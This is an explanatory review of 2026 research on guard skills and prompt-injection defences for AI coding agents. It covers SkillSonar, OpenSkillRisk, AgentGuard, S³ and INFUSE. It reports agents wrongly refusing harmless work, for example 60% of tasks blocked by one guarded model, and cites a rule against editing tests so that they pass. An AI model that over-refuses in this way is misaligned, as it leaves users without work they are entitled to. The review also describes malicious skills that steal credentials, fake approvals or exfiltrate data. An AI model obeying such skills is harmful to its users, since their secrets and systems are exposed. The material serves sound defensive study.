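The harmless tasks don't include a task skill, which makes them an easier test. They can show whether SkillSonar disrupts ordinary work, but not whether it interferes with a legitimate skill that needs to do something unusual, such as deleting old files.

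### How a search rewrote the guard

The team improved SkillSonar's text with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It explores a tree of options, spending most of its trials on promising branches and some on branches it has barely tried. Here each point in the tree is a complete version of the guard skill, and its branches are edited versions. The search works as follows:

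1. Run agents with the starting guard on a full set of attacks and harmless tasks, and record why each attack succeeded or failed.
2. Have a language model read this feedback and write three edited versions, each with small changes aimed at the failures.
3. Give each new version a cheaper test on a separate set of instances.
4. Choose the most promising version, run the full test on it, and edit it in turn.
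5. When the budget runs out, keep the version with the best score on the full test.

The score combines safety with several lesser goals:

s = (1 − ASR) + ε × (λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ − λ₃C − λ₄K)

U₁ is utility on harmless tasks and U₂ is utility on tasks under attack. C is how often the agent stops to ask for confirmation, and K is how many tokens it uses. The λs are the relative weights of these four terms, and ε is a small number that keeps all of them less important than ASR.

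Suppose ε is 0.05 and every λ is 1. Guard X has an ASR of 0.10, both utilities at 0.7, C at 0.2 and K at 0.5, so its score is 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.935. Guard Y has an ASR of 0.15, both utilities at 0.9, C at 0.1 and K at 0.5, so its score is 0.85 + 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.91. Guard X scores higher, although agents using guard Y do their tasks much better. With a score like this, a modest gain in safety outweighs a large loss of utility, though the model that writes the edits also receives feedback about lost utility.

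Step 4 uses a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which here amounts to:

UCT = Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Q is the version's average score on the cheaper tests, n is the number of tests in that average, and N is the number of visits to the version it came from. The constant c, set to 0.7, controls how strongly the search favours versions with few test results. If N is 10, a version that averages 0.80 over four tests has a UCT value of 1.33, while one that averages 0.72 over two tests has a value of 1.47. The search picks the second version because its average, though lower, is less certain.

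By default, the search stops after 10 iterations or 10 full evaluations, which allows for about 31 versions of the guard. It can stop sooner if ASR falls to 5%. In the reported run, ASR on the full test fell from 30.0% to 7.8% by the ninth iteration. So 70% of those attacks already failed with the starting guard, because the guard blocked them or the agent refused them.

The search changed no model's weights, but it needed labelled attacks and a lot of compute. Testing each version meant running agents through whole tasks, and the team served GLM-5, the agent model during the search, on eight high-end GPUs and the judge on four more. A deployer who installs the finished text doesn't have to repeat the search, just as someone who downloads Llama Guard doesn't have to train it.

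### Results with three models

The main test used GLM-5 in Claude Code, with 10 runs of each setup. The setups included a safety paragraph in the system prompt and AcceptEdits, a Claude Code permission setting. Yang and colleagues describe AcceptEdits as asking for confirmation before file edits and tool calls. A looser version waives confirmation for a few common commands on an allowlist.

| Defence | ASR, familiar | ASR, unseen | Utility, familiar | Utility, unseen | Tokens per run |
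|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.6% | 0.811 | 0.839 | 179,300 |
| Safety paragraph | 41.4% | 48.9% | 0.783 | 0.807 | 175,600 |
| AcceptEdits | 12.2% | 7.3% | 0.650 | 0.715 | 194,600 |
| AcceptEdits with allowlist | 46.0% | 61.0% | 0.811 | 0.832 | 197,800 |
| SkillSonar | 10.4% | 11.5% | 0.779 | 0.715 | 190,200 |

SkillSonar cut the attack success rate by about four fifths on both seen and unseen families. The safety paragraph, which takes far less work to prepare, cut it by less than a fifth.

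AcceptEdits is the stronger alternative to SkillSonar. On familiar attacks, SkillSonar kept much more utility at a similar ASR. On unseen attacks, AcceptEdits had a lower ASR and the same utility, so a deployer would have done at least as well with a setting that Claude Code already has. However, every request for confirmation got the same scripted reply. A careful user would approve harmless steps and refuse harmful ones, which could improve both defences, unless decision fatigue set in.

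Without a guard, only about half of the attacks succeeded, even though the judge had confirmed each one during construction. Agents can behave differently each time they run the same task, so the 10 repeats matter. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 are single estimates without repeats. Each cell in the next table gives the result without a guard and then with SkillSonar, and the last column is calculated from the average token counts.

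| Model | ASR, familiar | ASR, unseen | Utility, familiar | Utility, unseen | Utility, harmless tasks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 48.2% → 10.4% | 60.6% → 11.5% | 0.811 → 0.779 | 0.839 → 0.715 | 0.815 → 0.817 | +6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% → 9.6% | 70.7% → 25.4% | 0.764 → 0.730 | 0.737 → 0.750 | 0.827 → 0.836 | +16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% → 1.9% | 55.9% → 3.4% | 0.731 → 0.533 | 0.766 → 0.528 | 0.793 → 0.724 | −35% |

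GPT-5.4 had the lowest attack success rates, which correspond to one successful attack out of 52 and two out of 59. But it lost 27% of its utility on familiar attacks and 31% on unseen ones. Its utility also fell on harmless tasks, so it was probably applying the guard too strictly.

The 35% reduction in tokens is probably part of the same problem, since an agent that stops halfway through a task uses fewer tokens. With AcceptEdits, GPT-5.4 used about as few tokens as with SkillSonar, and its utility was even lower, at 0.363 and 0.258. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, kept nearly all its utility and used more tokens, but a quarter of the unseen attacks still succeeded.

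All the token counts come from runs under attack. Most of a deployer's traffic would be harmless, and the overhead there could be different.

The guard was less effective in OpenClaw, another agent program that can load skills. SkillSonar reduced ASR from 48–62% to 23–27% across GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Token use rose by 30% for GLM-5 and 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The skill's text was the same, so its effects on ASR and token use both depend on the software that runs the agent.

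The text transfers well between models. Yang and colleagues ran the search with GLM-5 and gave the result to the other models unchanged. A guard from a separate search with Kimi-K2.6 had an ASR of 11.2% on GLM-5 for familiar attacks, close to the 10.4% of GLM-5's own guard. A deployer who changes models may therefore not need a new search, whereas a direction for harmful intent has to be refitted to each new model.

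### Familiar and unseen kinds of harm

The results for each family, from five runs on GLM-5, complicate the idea that unseen attacks are harder.

| Family | Example | Used in the search | ASR, no guard | ASR, SkillSonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources and reliability | Endless retries | Yes | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Execution safety | Running downloaded code | Yes | 48.6% | 5.7% |
| Specification integrity | Hidden instructions in a skill | Yes | 41.2% | 5.9% |
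| Operational side effects | Unrequested changes to source code | Yes | 36.7% | 18.3% |
| Privacy and data flow | Sending secrets to an outside service | No | 67.7% | 6.2% |
| Capability control | Faking the user's approval | No | 59.4% | 14.5% |

The biggest improvement was in privacy, even though the search never used that category, and the smallest was in operational side effects, which the search did use. An unrequested edit to source code may be hard to recognise because coding agents routinely edit source code, whereas few tasks require sending passwords to an unknown recipient.

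The two held-out families are also "unseen" only in the sense that the search used no examples of them. The guard's designers knew about the harms involved, and SkillSonar's description of R3 actions includes them: covert data theft, unauthorised access to credentials, fake approval records and the suppression of confirmations. The result is good evidence that the search didn't merely fit the guard to its 95 training attacks, but weaker evidence about how the guard handles harms missing from its description.

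### Loading the guard and packaging its text

Yang and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to find out how much it matters. One removed explicit invocation, the instruction to call SkillSonar "before taking any action" and follow its decision. The skill was still installed, but the agent decided whether to open it.

| Setup on GLM-5 | ASR, familiar | ASR, unseen | Utility, harmless tasks |
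|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, agent decides whether to open it | 40.0% | 58.2% | 0.756 |
| Installed, with explicit invocation | 10.4% | 10.9% | 0.767 |

Installing SkillSonar alone gave little protection, especially against attacks from unseen families, about 61% of which succeeded in the main test when there was no guard. The weak protection fits the way agents choose skills, by matching descriptions to the user's request.

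The ablation can't isolate the effect of the guard's text, because the extra instruction may by itself make the agent more cautious. Testing that would require a third setup, in which the instruction points to a skill with no useful content.

The other ablation kept the policy but changed its format. The team copied all the parts of SkillSonar that affect its decisions into one long system prompt, which stays in the model's context throughout the task.

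| Setup on GLM-5 | ASR, familiar | ASR, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Policy as a system prompt | 35.3% | 43.7% |
| Same policy as a skill | 10.4% | 10.9% |

The skill also used about 21% fewer tokens than the system prompt and left the agent with higher utility under attack. The short safety paragraph in the main test had ASRs of 41.4% and 48.9%. Replacing it with the full policy in the same position would therefore have lowered these rates by only five or six points, so having the right text in the context is evidently not enough.

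Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the skill's modular format. That is plausible, since an agent using a skill can open the part it needs shortly before it acts, instead of having to recall a rule from a long prompt. But the skill also requires the agent to make a tool call, so it reads the policy as the result of a step it has just taken. The experiment shows that the skill as a whole works better than a system prompt, but not whether the modules, the timing or the tool call is responsible. Deployers can use the skill without knowing this, but it would help anyone designing a new guard skill decide which part to keep.

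### Comparison with a trained guard and with rules

The paper's appendix compares SkillSonar with a fine-tuned guard model and with a set of rules, both of which check each action from outside the agent.

The rules use a small language that *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced for this purpose. Each rule has three main parts: a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. In the paper's example for a banking agent, the rule triggers when the agent is about to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, asks the user. Other rules can stop the agent, run a different action or have a language model reconsider the plan. In the paper's own tests, such rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs and added only milliseconds of delay.

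The trained guard is TS-Guard, a 7-billion-parameter model from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026). It reads the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and the proposed tool call, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe. Mou and colleagues fine-tuned it by reinforcement learning on about 2,200 labelled tool calls, with a reward of 1 for getting all three judgements right and a deduction of a third for each mistake.

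The agent receives TS-Guard's explanation and can then try something else. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections, this feedback cut the attack success rate against a GPT-4o agent from 56.2% to 1.2% and raised the agent's utility from 26.9% to 42.8%.

Neither defence did nearly as well on SCOPE-R. In this comparison, familiar attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time without a guard, and utility on harmless tasks was 0.757.

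| Guard | Weights updated for guarding | ASR, familiar | ASR, unseen | Utility, harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec rules | No | 29.4% | 57.6% | 0.642 |
| TS-Guard | Yes | 41.2% | 49.2% | 0.703 |
| SkillSonar | No | 10.4% | 10.9% | 0.767 |

The AgentSpec rules blocked some familiar attacks but hardly any unseen ones, and they cut utility under familiar attacks from 0.829 to 0.581. Some unseen attacks are hard to catch with rules because they use ordinary actions. Faking a user's approval, for example, may only require writing a line to a file. The result also depends on which rules Yang and colleagues wrote when they adapted AgentSpec to Claude Code, so another team's rules might do better.

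TS-Guard's failure is more interesting because it had done so well on prompt injection. Its training data covered harmful requests from users and instructions injected by third parties. In SCOPE-R, the user's request is harmless and the bad instruction comes from a skill the agent is supposed to follow, so TS-Guard may have detected no sign of an attack. Two of Yang's colleagues, Lijun Li and Jing Shao, helped create TS-Guard, so poor programming is a less likely explanation.

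The comparison still gives SkillSonar an advantage. The search tuned SkillSonar's text on 95 attacks generated by the same process as the test attacks, whereas TS-Guard was trained on other datasets. The TS-Guard and AgentSpec figures also come from one run each, while SkillSonar's are averages of five. A fairer test would first fine-tune TS-Guard on the same 95 attacks. The result is a reason not to rely on a ready-made trained guard for a kind of attack it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't establish that a guard skill is better than training.

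### Two outside benchmarks

Yang and colleagues also tried SkillSonar on two benchmarks that they hadn't used to tune it. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has 155 cases in which the user's request is harmless but a skill or one of its supporting files is malicious. A short program for each case checks whether the harm occurred. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has 60 long tasks for agents, 10 of them about safety. The safety tasks include prompt injections hidden in documents, passwords left in a project's history and dangerous system commands.

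| Defence | SkillSafetyBench, ASR | WildClawBench, safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 38% |
| Safety paragraph | 83.3% | 43% |
| AcceptEdits | Timed out | 41% |
| AcceptEdits with allowlist | 64.3% | 45% |
| SkillSonar | 52.9% | 54% |

SkillSonar was the best defence on both benchmarks, but more than half of the SkillSafetyBench attacks still succeeded against it. Its ASR there was about five times its ASR on SCOPE-R. AcceptEdits with an allowlist gave almost no protection on SCOPE-R, but on SkillSafetyBench its ASR was within 12 points of SkillSonar's.

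The 93.3% ASR without a guard is far above the benchmark's own results, which ranged from 15.5% to 50.3% across the nine combinations of agent and model that Jin and colleagues tested. Claude Code with GLM-5.1, a close relative of the model in the main SkillSonar experiment, had an ASR of 33.5%. The two teams probably used different cases or standards for success. The ranking of the defences may still hold, but 52.9% is an unreliable estimate of how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

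The WildClawBench result rests on only 10 safety tasks, so the gain of 16 points equals about one and a half tasks. Both benchmarks come largely from the same Shanghai laboratory as SkillSonar, although Yang and colleagues call them independently developed, and Jing Shao is also one of Ding's co-authors. A test by an unconnected group would be more convincing.

Against attacks adapted to the finished guard, SkillSonar cut ASR by about half, a smaller reduction than in the main test.

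### Limitations

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even when SkillSonar is explicitly invoked, the agent may fail to read it, misapply it or ignore its decision. A more advanced malicious skill could try to override the guard's rules. ClawHub's *SKILL Sonar* (2026), an automated review of the public version, notes that the skill ranks its own rules alongside the system prompt as "binding", and advises users not to give the skill that much authority. A malicious skill could claim the same rank for its own rules.

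The team lists three other limitations. The search and the results both rely on a judge model, whose mistakes could affect either. The search was small, with at most 10 full evaluations, and a larger one might improve the guard further, though probably with diminishing returns. Few other guards exist for agents that load skills, so Yang and colleagues describe the defences they compared as practical reference points rather than a complete set of rivals. They recommend using SkillSonar as one layer of protection, alongside vetting skills before installation, permission controls, sandboxing, logging and human oversight.

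## Other agent trials of safety skills

Yang and colleagues found that SkillSonar gave little protection when the agent could choose whether to open it. The same problem appeared in other 2026 trials with different guards and models. Some also measured how the agent behaves when it does use the guard, which can include refusing a good deal of harmless work.

### Optional and always-loaded guards

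In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) collected 175,891 English-language skills from two public marketplaces and filtered them down to 263 risky ones. Of these, 139 are plainly malicious, including a monitoring skill that tells the agent to collect SSH keys and cloud passwords. The other 124 are risky only in some contexts. One helps write guides to a company's software and sends the text to an outside service, which is a leak unless the user has approved that service.

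Each skill comes with a harmless user request and a sandbox that records what the agent tries to do. A judge model classifies whether the agent attempted the dangerous step. On a sample of the harder cases, two other judge models matched its verdicts 89% and 79% of the time, so the ASR figures are approximate. Every agent had a short system prompt telling it not to treat third-party skills as trusted authorities, so even the "no guard" runs had some protection.

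The team sorted the risks into seven categories, such as harvesting data and gaining new privileges, and wrote a guard skill based on them. In one setup, the guard skill was in the skill folder and the agent decided whether to load it. In the other, the agent always loaded it before using the third-party skill. The team also ran both setups on 40 harmless skills and counted how often the agent wrongly blocked the task.

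| Model | ASR, no guard | ASR, optional | ASR, always loaded | Wrongly blocked, optional | Wrongly blocked, always loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 39% | 35% | 28% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 43% | 22% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 16% | 7% | 5% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32% | 30% | 14% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Average | 34% | 31% | 18% | 1.88% | 22.50% |

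The optional guard lowered ASR by about 3 points on average, and the always-loaded guard lowered it by about 16. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent consults an optional guard only if it suspects a risk, and the risky skills look useful. Always loading the guard also raised the share of runs in which the agent warned the user, from 45% to 81%. A warning can help even after the agent has done something unsafe, because the user can, for example, change a leaked password.

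Wrongful blocking averaged 22.50%, mostly because Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 24 of the 40 harmless tasks. The other three models together blocked 12 of 120, or 10%. Even without the guard, Claude Haiku 4.5 warned the user and abandoned the task in 17% of the risky cases, compared with 5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and 0.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The models rank in the same order for wrongful blocking with the guard always loaded. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the two that blocked most both ran in Claude Code, so the software may have contributed. Still, a deployer could check how often a model abandons tasks before giving it a guard skill.

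The paper gives no rate of wrongful blocking without a guard. The low rates with the optional guard suggest that agents rarely refused these tasks on their own. The rates for individual models are imprecise because there were only 40 harmless skills. Gemini 3 Flash's 5% rate is based on two blocked skills, and its true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 17%.

Some of the remaining unsafe behaviour was unrelated to the risky skills. When the team removed those skills and gave the agents the same tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 still acted unsafely in about 6% of cases, so its 7% with the guard is close to the best that any defence against risky skills could achieve. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini had much more room for improvement. It acted unsafely in about 9% of cases without a risky skill and in 28% with both a risky skill and the guard.

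### A guard written from the test's own categories

Liu and colleagues built their seven categories by reading 100 skills from the same filtered collection that supplied the benchmark. The guard's author therefore had a description of every kind of attack in the test, which a deployer facing new attacks wouldn't have. This affects the comparison between optional and always-loaded guards less, because both used the same text, but the drop from 34% to 18% may be larger than the guard would produce elsewhere. SkillSonar, too, did much worse on an outside benchmark than on its own.

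*SkillShield* (2026) distinguishes two ways to write a security skill for coding agents. One is to extract signatures from the text of known attacks, such as the command "rm -rf" or the path to a password file. Signatures are easy to inspect, but an attacker can evade them by rephrasing the command. The other is to derive general principles from runs in which the agent failed to refuse, which may work better against new forms of attack. The OpenSkillRisk guard starts from seven broad categories of harm, so it should cope with new examples of those harms, but how it would handle a harm outside them is unknown.

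Results for a trained guard suggest that a fixed list of dangers leaves gaps. In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on recordings of agents carrying out tasks based on a hand-written list of risks. It caught 61% of the unsafe runs in an outside benchmark. Adding risks and attack methods from recent research raised this to 80%, and also generating more examples of the kinds of case it got wrong raised it to 91%. These results apply only indirectly to guards that follow written instructions, because a general model may fill more gaps by itself than a small classifier can.

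A better test of the OpenSkillRisk guard would be to write it from five of the seven categories and test it on the other two. It would also help to separate the guarded results for context-dependent risks from those for plainly malicious skills, which the paper doesn't do. Without a guard, context-dependent risks had an average ASR of 35.6% across all agents, compared with 22.0% for plainly malicious skills.

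### Hand-written and retrieved skills in BraveGuard

Feng and colleagues mainly studied trained guards, but they also tried two kinds of safety skill in OpenClaw. One was "shell-safe-exec", a hand-written skill from the ClawHub registry. The other setup used AutoSkills, which retrieves reusable skills and adds them to the agent's context while it works. They measured "attack performance" on AgentHazard, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by agents that use computers, where lower scores mean a better defence.

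| Agent model and test | No skill | Hand-written skill | Retrieved skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, "strongest" subset | 89.73 | 85.51 | 85.93 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, full benchmark | 78.98 | 77.63 | 81.95 |

None of these changes is large. Judging from its other scores, the "strongest" subset has 263 cases, so the skills stopped about 10 or 11 attacks there, which could be chance. The full benchmark has 2,653 cases, according to Liu and colleagues, so if the scores are percentages of cases, about 79 more attacks succeeded with the retrieved skills. This increase is the only difference in the table that looks too large to be chance.

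Feng and colleagues give several reasons for the uneven results. A skill can make an agent better at carrying out tasks without making it safer, which makes matters worse when the task is an attack. A retrieved skill may also be too broad, unrelated to the current danger or activated at the wrong time. They suggest having a trained guard decide when to activate a skill and which one to use.

The attacks are also hard to recognise one step at a time. In one of BraveGuard's training tasks, the user asks the agent to list some configuration files for an "audit", write a script that reads them, encode the contents and send the result to a web address for "compliance verification". A rule about dangerous shell commands might not apply until the last step, if at all.

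The trained guards had a different task from the skills, which had to change what an agent did. Feng and colleagues gave each guard complete recordings of an agent's runs and asked whether the runs were unsafe. On runs by GPT-5.5, their three trained guards had an average accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 38.8% for seven existing guard models. The trained guards' results look far better than the skills' results, but the trial can't determine which approach would prevent more harm, because the guards only had to label what an agent had already done.

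The guards also raised many false alarms, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. Judging by the published scores, about 74% of the recorded runs were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have been about 74% accurate. The trained guards caught 91% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged about 42% of the safe ones. GPT-5.4, used as a prompted judge, caught 85% and wrongly flagged about 57%. The safe runs were mostly failed attacks, so ordinary work should cause fewer false alarms, but a guard like this could still interrupt an agent often.

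### Rules learned from agents' mistakes

Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, used past failures to write a guard skill for coding agents. They analysed 461 recordings of agents going wrong and merged the findings into 15 sets of rules. A rule specifies when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, a safer alternative and the stage of work. One of their simplified examples covers an agent that has to fix a bug exposed by a failing test:

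- **When:** the task is to fix the source code, and a test exposes the bug.
- **Do not:** change the test so that it passes.
- **Unless:** the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- **Instead:** fix the code and run the test again.
- **Apply at:** changes to the project and validation.

The agent consults a main skill before acting on each instruction. It uses that skill to identify the kind of work, such as running commands or changing files, and to open only the relevant rules. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide whether a situation is dangerous before it looks for guidance.

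Dai and Wang tested the guard on 100 other tasks, running Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code three times on each task with the guard and three times without it. Every task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the guard, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share that completed the task successfully rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The guarded agent's over-refusal rate was 19.3%.

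Abnormal behaviour fell by 42 percentage points, but success rose by only 13. If no run counted as both abnormal and successful, the share of runs that were neither grew from about 9% to 38%. Much of the improvement came from replacing bad behaviour with unfinished work. That may be worthwhile if it stops the agent from deleting a folder, but not if it only stops the agent from editing an extra file.

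The test tasks came from the same dataset as the recordings, and all runs used one codebase, the Python library Click, so the rules may work less well on other projects. Because every task had a planted problem, the over-refusal rate doesn't apply directly to ordinary coding.

### Turning existing safety methods into skills

In *S³*, Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026) use "safety skill" in a different sense. Their skills belong to a separate guard agent, which watches the main agent and can intervene. They argue that an agent shouldn't control its own safety enforcement. The separate guard makes *S³* closer to GuardAgent than to SkillSonar, although its instructions are in a skill format similar to SkillSonar's.

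The skills come from existing safety methods. Another language-model agent converts each method in four steps:

1. It reads the method's paper or documentation and extracts what the method checks, when, how, and what it does about a risk.
2. It writes this up as a skill file.
3. It generates safe and unsafe test cases from the file and runs the guard agent on them.
4. It revises the file using the failed cases. The testing and revision continue until every case passes or the agent reaches a set number of rounds.

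The test cases come from the skill file, so if the agent misunderstands the original method in step 1, the tests can contain the same misunderstanding. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared the finished skills with the original methods separately. The table shows how many hazardous cases each version blocked and how often the final skill's decision differed from the original's.

| Stage of the agent's work | Method | Original | First draft | Final skill | Decisions that differed |
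|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | LangChain guardrail | 63.7% | 55.6% | 61.5% | 3.7% |
| Retrieved memory | A-MemGuard | 98.5% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Plan | AgentSpec, with rules in plain language | 92.6% | 79.3% | 97.0% | 5.9% |
| Choice of tool | AgentSpec | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Effects of a tool call | AIR | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 0% |
| Tool's reply | ParseData | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 0% |

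The final skills closely match the originals, and neither version blocked any harmless cases. Three of the first drafts had blocked 4% to 7% of them, so testing and revision helped.

AgentSpec's perfect match is less impressive than it looks because its skill instructs the guard agent to run a Python script and copy the verdict without reconsidering it. Converting AgentSpec to a skill lets S³ manage it in the same way as every other method, but adds a language model call to a check that ordinary code can do alone. AgentSpec's own checks took milliseconds.

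Xiao and colleagues then tested the whole system on simulated household tasks with tools such as "put" and "pour". Each task combined a harmless job with a dangerous one, for example moving a book and then heating a credit card in a microwave. The dangerous part could enter at any of the six stages. With all its skills, S³ prevented every dangerous outcome and completed the harmless job in 97.8% to 100% of tasks.

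At five of the six stages, the matching skill alone achieved 97% to 100% on that measure. At the sixth, user input, the LangChain skill achieved 60.7%. Combining the skills therefore mainly adds coverage. The AgentSpec skill kept ASR at or below 2.2% for five of the six kinds of risk, but its ASR was 97.8% when something went wrong during the tool call itself. AIR handled that case by repairing the damage afterwards, such as by switching off an appliance and wiping up spilled water.

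These near-perfect scores probably won't carry over to other settings. Xiao and colleagues built the benchmark and acknowledge that they tailored the AgentSpec and AIR rules to it. All three researchers had also helped create AgentSpec, AIR or both. AgentSpec did much worse in Yang and colleagues' trial, which used different rules and attacks.

Xiao and colleagues measure overhead by counting calls to the guard agent. The full system averaged 10 to 16 calls per task, compared with 25 to 37 without a simple filter that skips unnecessary checks. The paper gives no times or token counts, so readers can't tell how much slower the skills are than the original methods. A smaller guard model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did nearly as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which could cut the cost of each call. The team has published the code and a Safety Skill Library that others can contribute to.

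### Getting a skill used without blocking ordinary work

A guard seems to work best when something other than the agent's own suspicion triggers it. Loading it before every third-party skill, as in OpenSkillRisk, or before every instruction, as in *AgentGuard*, gives the agent the rules before it notices any danger. S³ goes further by using ordinary software to detect the stage of work and select the skills for it. Retrieval in BraveGuard was also automatic, but AutoSkills wasn't designed to look for danger.

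Whether a guard wrongly blocks harmless work depends more on what it tells the agent to do about a risk than on how reliably it triggers. The clearest evidence comes from S³, which Xiao and colleagues tested with and without its recovery step. Without recovery, the guard still detected every risk, but the agent safely completed at most 15% of the tasks, compared with nearly all of them with recovery on. With recovery on, the guard removes the dangerous part, tells the main agent to skip it and lets the harmless job continue. For instance, if a tool's reply contains a prompt injection, the guard deletes the injected text and passes on the rest.

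Three teams ran Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, each with a different guard skill. It wrongly blocked 60% of harmless tasks with the OpenSkillRisk guard and had an over-refusal rate of 19.3% with AgentGuard's, while SkillSonar didn't lower its utility on harmless tasks. This may be partly because SkillSonar's instructions allow the agent to narrow an action or ask the user before resorting to a block. But SkillSonar also had the easiest test, since its harmless tasks involved no third-party skill. Separating these explanations would require running all three guards on OpenSkillRisk's 40 harmless skills.

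Narrow rules with stated exceptions should also reduce wrongful blocking. When *SafeEvolve* (2026) updates its bank of safety skills, it prompts for each skill's scope, trigger conditions and a safe way to recover. But *No Attack Required* (2026) notes that different agents, or the same agent on different runs, may interpret a plain-language rule differently. For example, "Require confirmation before deletion" could apply to every temporary file or only to the user's documents.

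*SkillGuard* (2026) uses hooks to enforce a list of permissions for each skill, so it relies less on how the agent reads a rule. A guard skill is more useful for questions that such a list can't settle, such as whether a permitted action serves the user's request.

### Chat models

Searches found no published test of a guard skill on a chat model without tools, so the evidence for skills comes from agents. A chat model without tools can't open a skill file when it needs one, so the application would have to put the skill's text in the system prompt. SkillSonar's policy was much less effective when placed there.

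S³ comes closest to a test on chat, because its LangChain skill checks a user's message before the agent acts on it. That skill blocked 61.5% of hazardous requests and no harmless ones. All the requests were instructions to a simulated household robot, so the result is weak evidence of how the skill would handle requests for malware or medical advice.

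## Experiments on prompt-injection defences with and without training

An agent should send a file to a colleague when its user asks, but if it finds the same request on a web page, the request is a prompt injection and the agent should ignore it. Only the source of the request makes it wrong. The wording is the same in both cases and mentions nothing dangerous, so a classifier trained to recognise hate speech or weapons has nothing to detect.

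### Why the source of a text matters

Meta's first Prompt Guard, a small classifier for detecting attacks on language models, had three labels. Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists them as benign, jailbreak (an explicit attempt to override the model's instructions) and injection (instructions that seem out of place). The injection label was for filtering third-party material.

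In an online discussion titled *Model is extremely sensitive to the word "ignore"*, a user complained that the classifier labelled "I don't think he will ignore you" an injection with 100% confidence. Meta replied that the label was meant for tool output, and that the same sentence would count as safe in a user's message. The classifier received only the text, so the deployer had to keep track of where the text came from.

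Prompt Guard 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* explains that the earlier version's injection label was too broad to be useful. The new version labels text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the text is harmful. A plain request on a web page could therefore divert an agent without counting as malicious.

### The main kinds of defence

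Several defences need no training:

- **Reminders** tell the model to follow only the user's task. A "sandwich" repeats the task after the untrusted text.
- **Markers** show the model where untrusted text begins and ends.
- **Rewriting** has a model paraphrase the untrusted text as neutral information, in the hope of removing any commands.
- **A prompted filter** is a prompted judge that blocks text containing an injection.

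Training can produce a separate detector, such as Prompt Guard 2, or change the model that performs the user's task. StruQ fine-tunes that model to follow instructions in a trusted section of its input and treat everything in another section as data. SecAlign trains it to prefer a reply that does the user's task over one that follows the injected instructions. A third approach trains only the delimiters around the text and leaves the model's existing weights unchanged.

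### Five defences on the same agents

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Its benchmark has 40 tasks, such as fixing a bug or organising files, and 56 attacks hidden in material the agent reads. Without a defence, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 19.6% across 19 models.

To compare defences, the team chose 20 of the attacks and up to 10 tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. They tested five models with each defence and without one, in 5,130 runs. Attacks in this subset succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence, so the results are useful for comparing defences but don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

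| Defence | Mean ASR | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | |
| Instructional hardening | 14.3% | −43.9 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 25.7% | −32.5 |
| Rewriting | 41.9% | −16.3 |
| Qwen3Guard as a filter | 43.8% | −14.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 as a filter | 44.0% | −14.2 |

Instructional hardening is a reminder that puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only what is inside them, and repeats this after every piece of material the agent reads. It cut the attack success rate by three quarters on average, and to 1.4% on Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models.

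Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3, two safety classifiers fine-tuned to recognise harmful content, as detectors of prompt injection. They asked each guard whether a text was an attempt to override instructions or inject malicious behaviour, and required a one-word answer. This was not the guards' main purpose, so they were in effect prompted judges rather than trained detectors. Their poor results are a good reason not to use a content classifier as an injection filter, but are weak evidence about detectors trained for injection, such as Prompt Guard 2, which the comparison didn't include.

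The prompt-based defences affected the agents' ordinary work very differently from model to model. Hardening raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini, probably because agents that ignored the injections could get on with their tasks. It lowered the share by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. Markers lowered it by 18.3 points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 points for GPT-4o-mini. A deployer would therefore need to test a reminder on the model it will protect.

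Gaps in the testing probably make the prompt-based defences look worse than they are. On four of the five models, the team ran hardening, markers and rewriting on only seven of the 10 tasks. Across the full benchmark, attacks succeeded about 43% of the time on those seven tasks and 22% on the other three. The two guards were apparently tested on the three easier tasks as well, so hardening's lead over them may be larger than the table shows.

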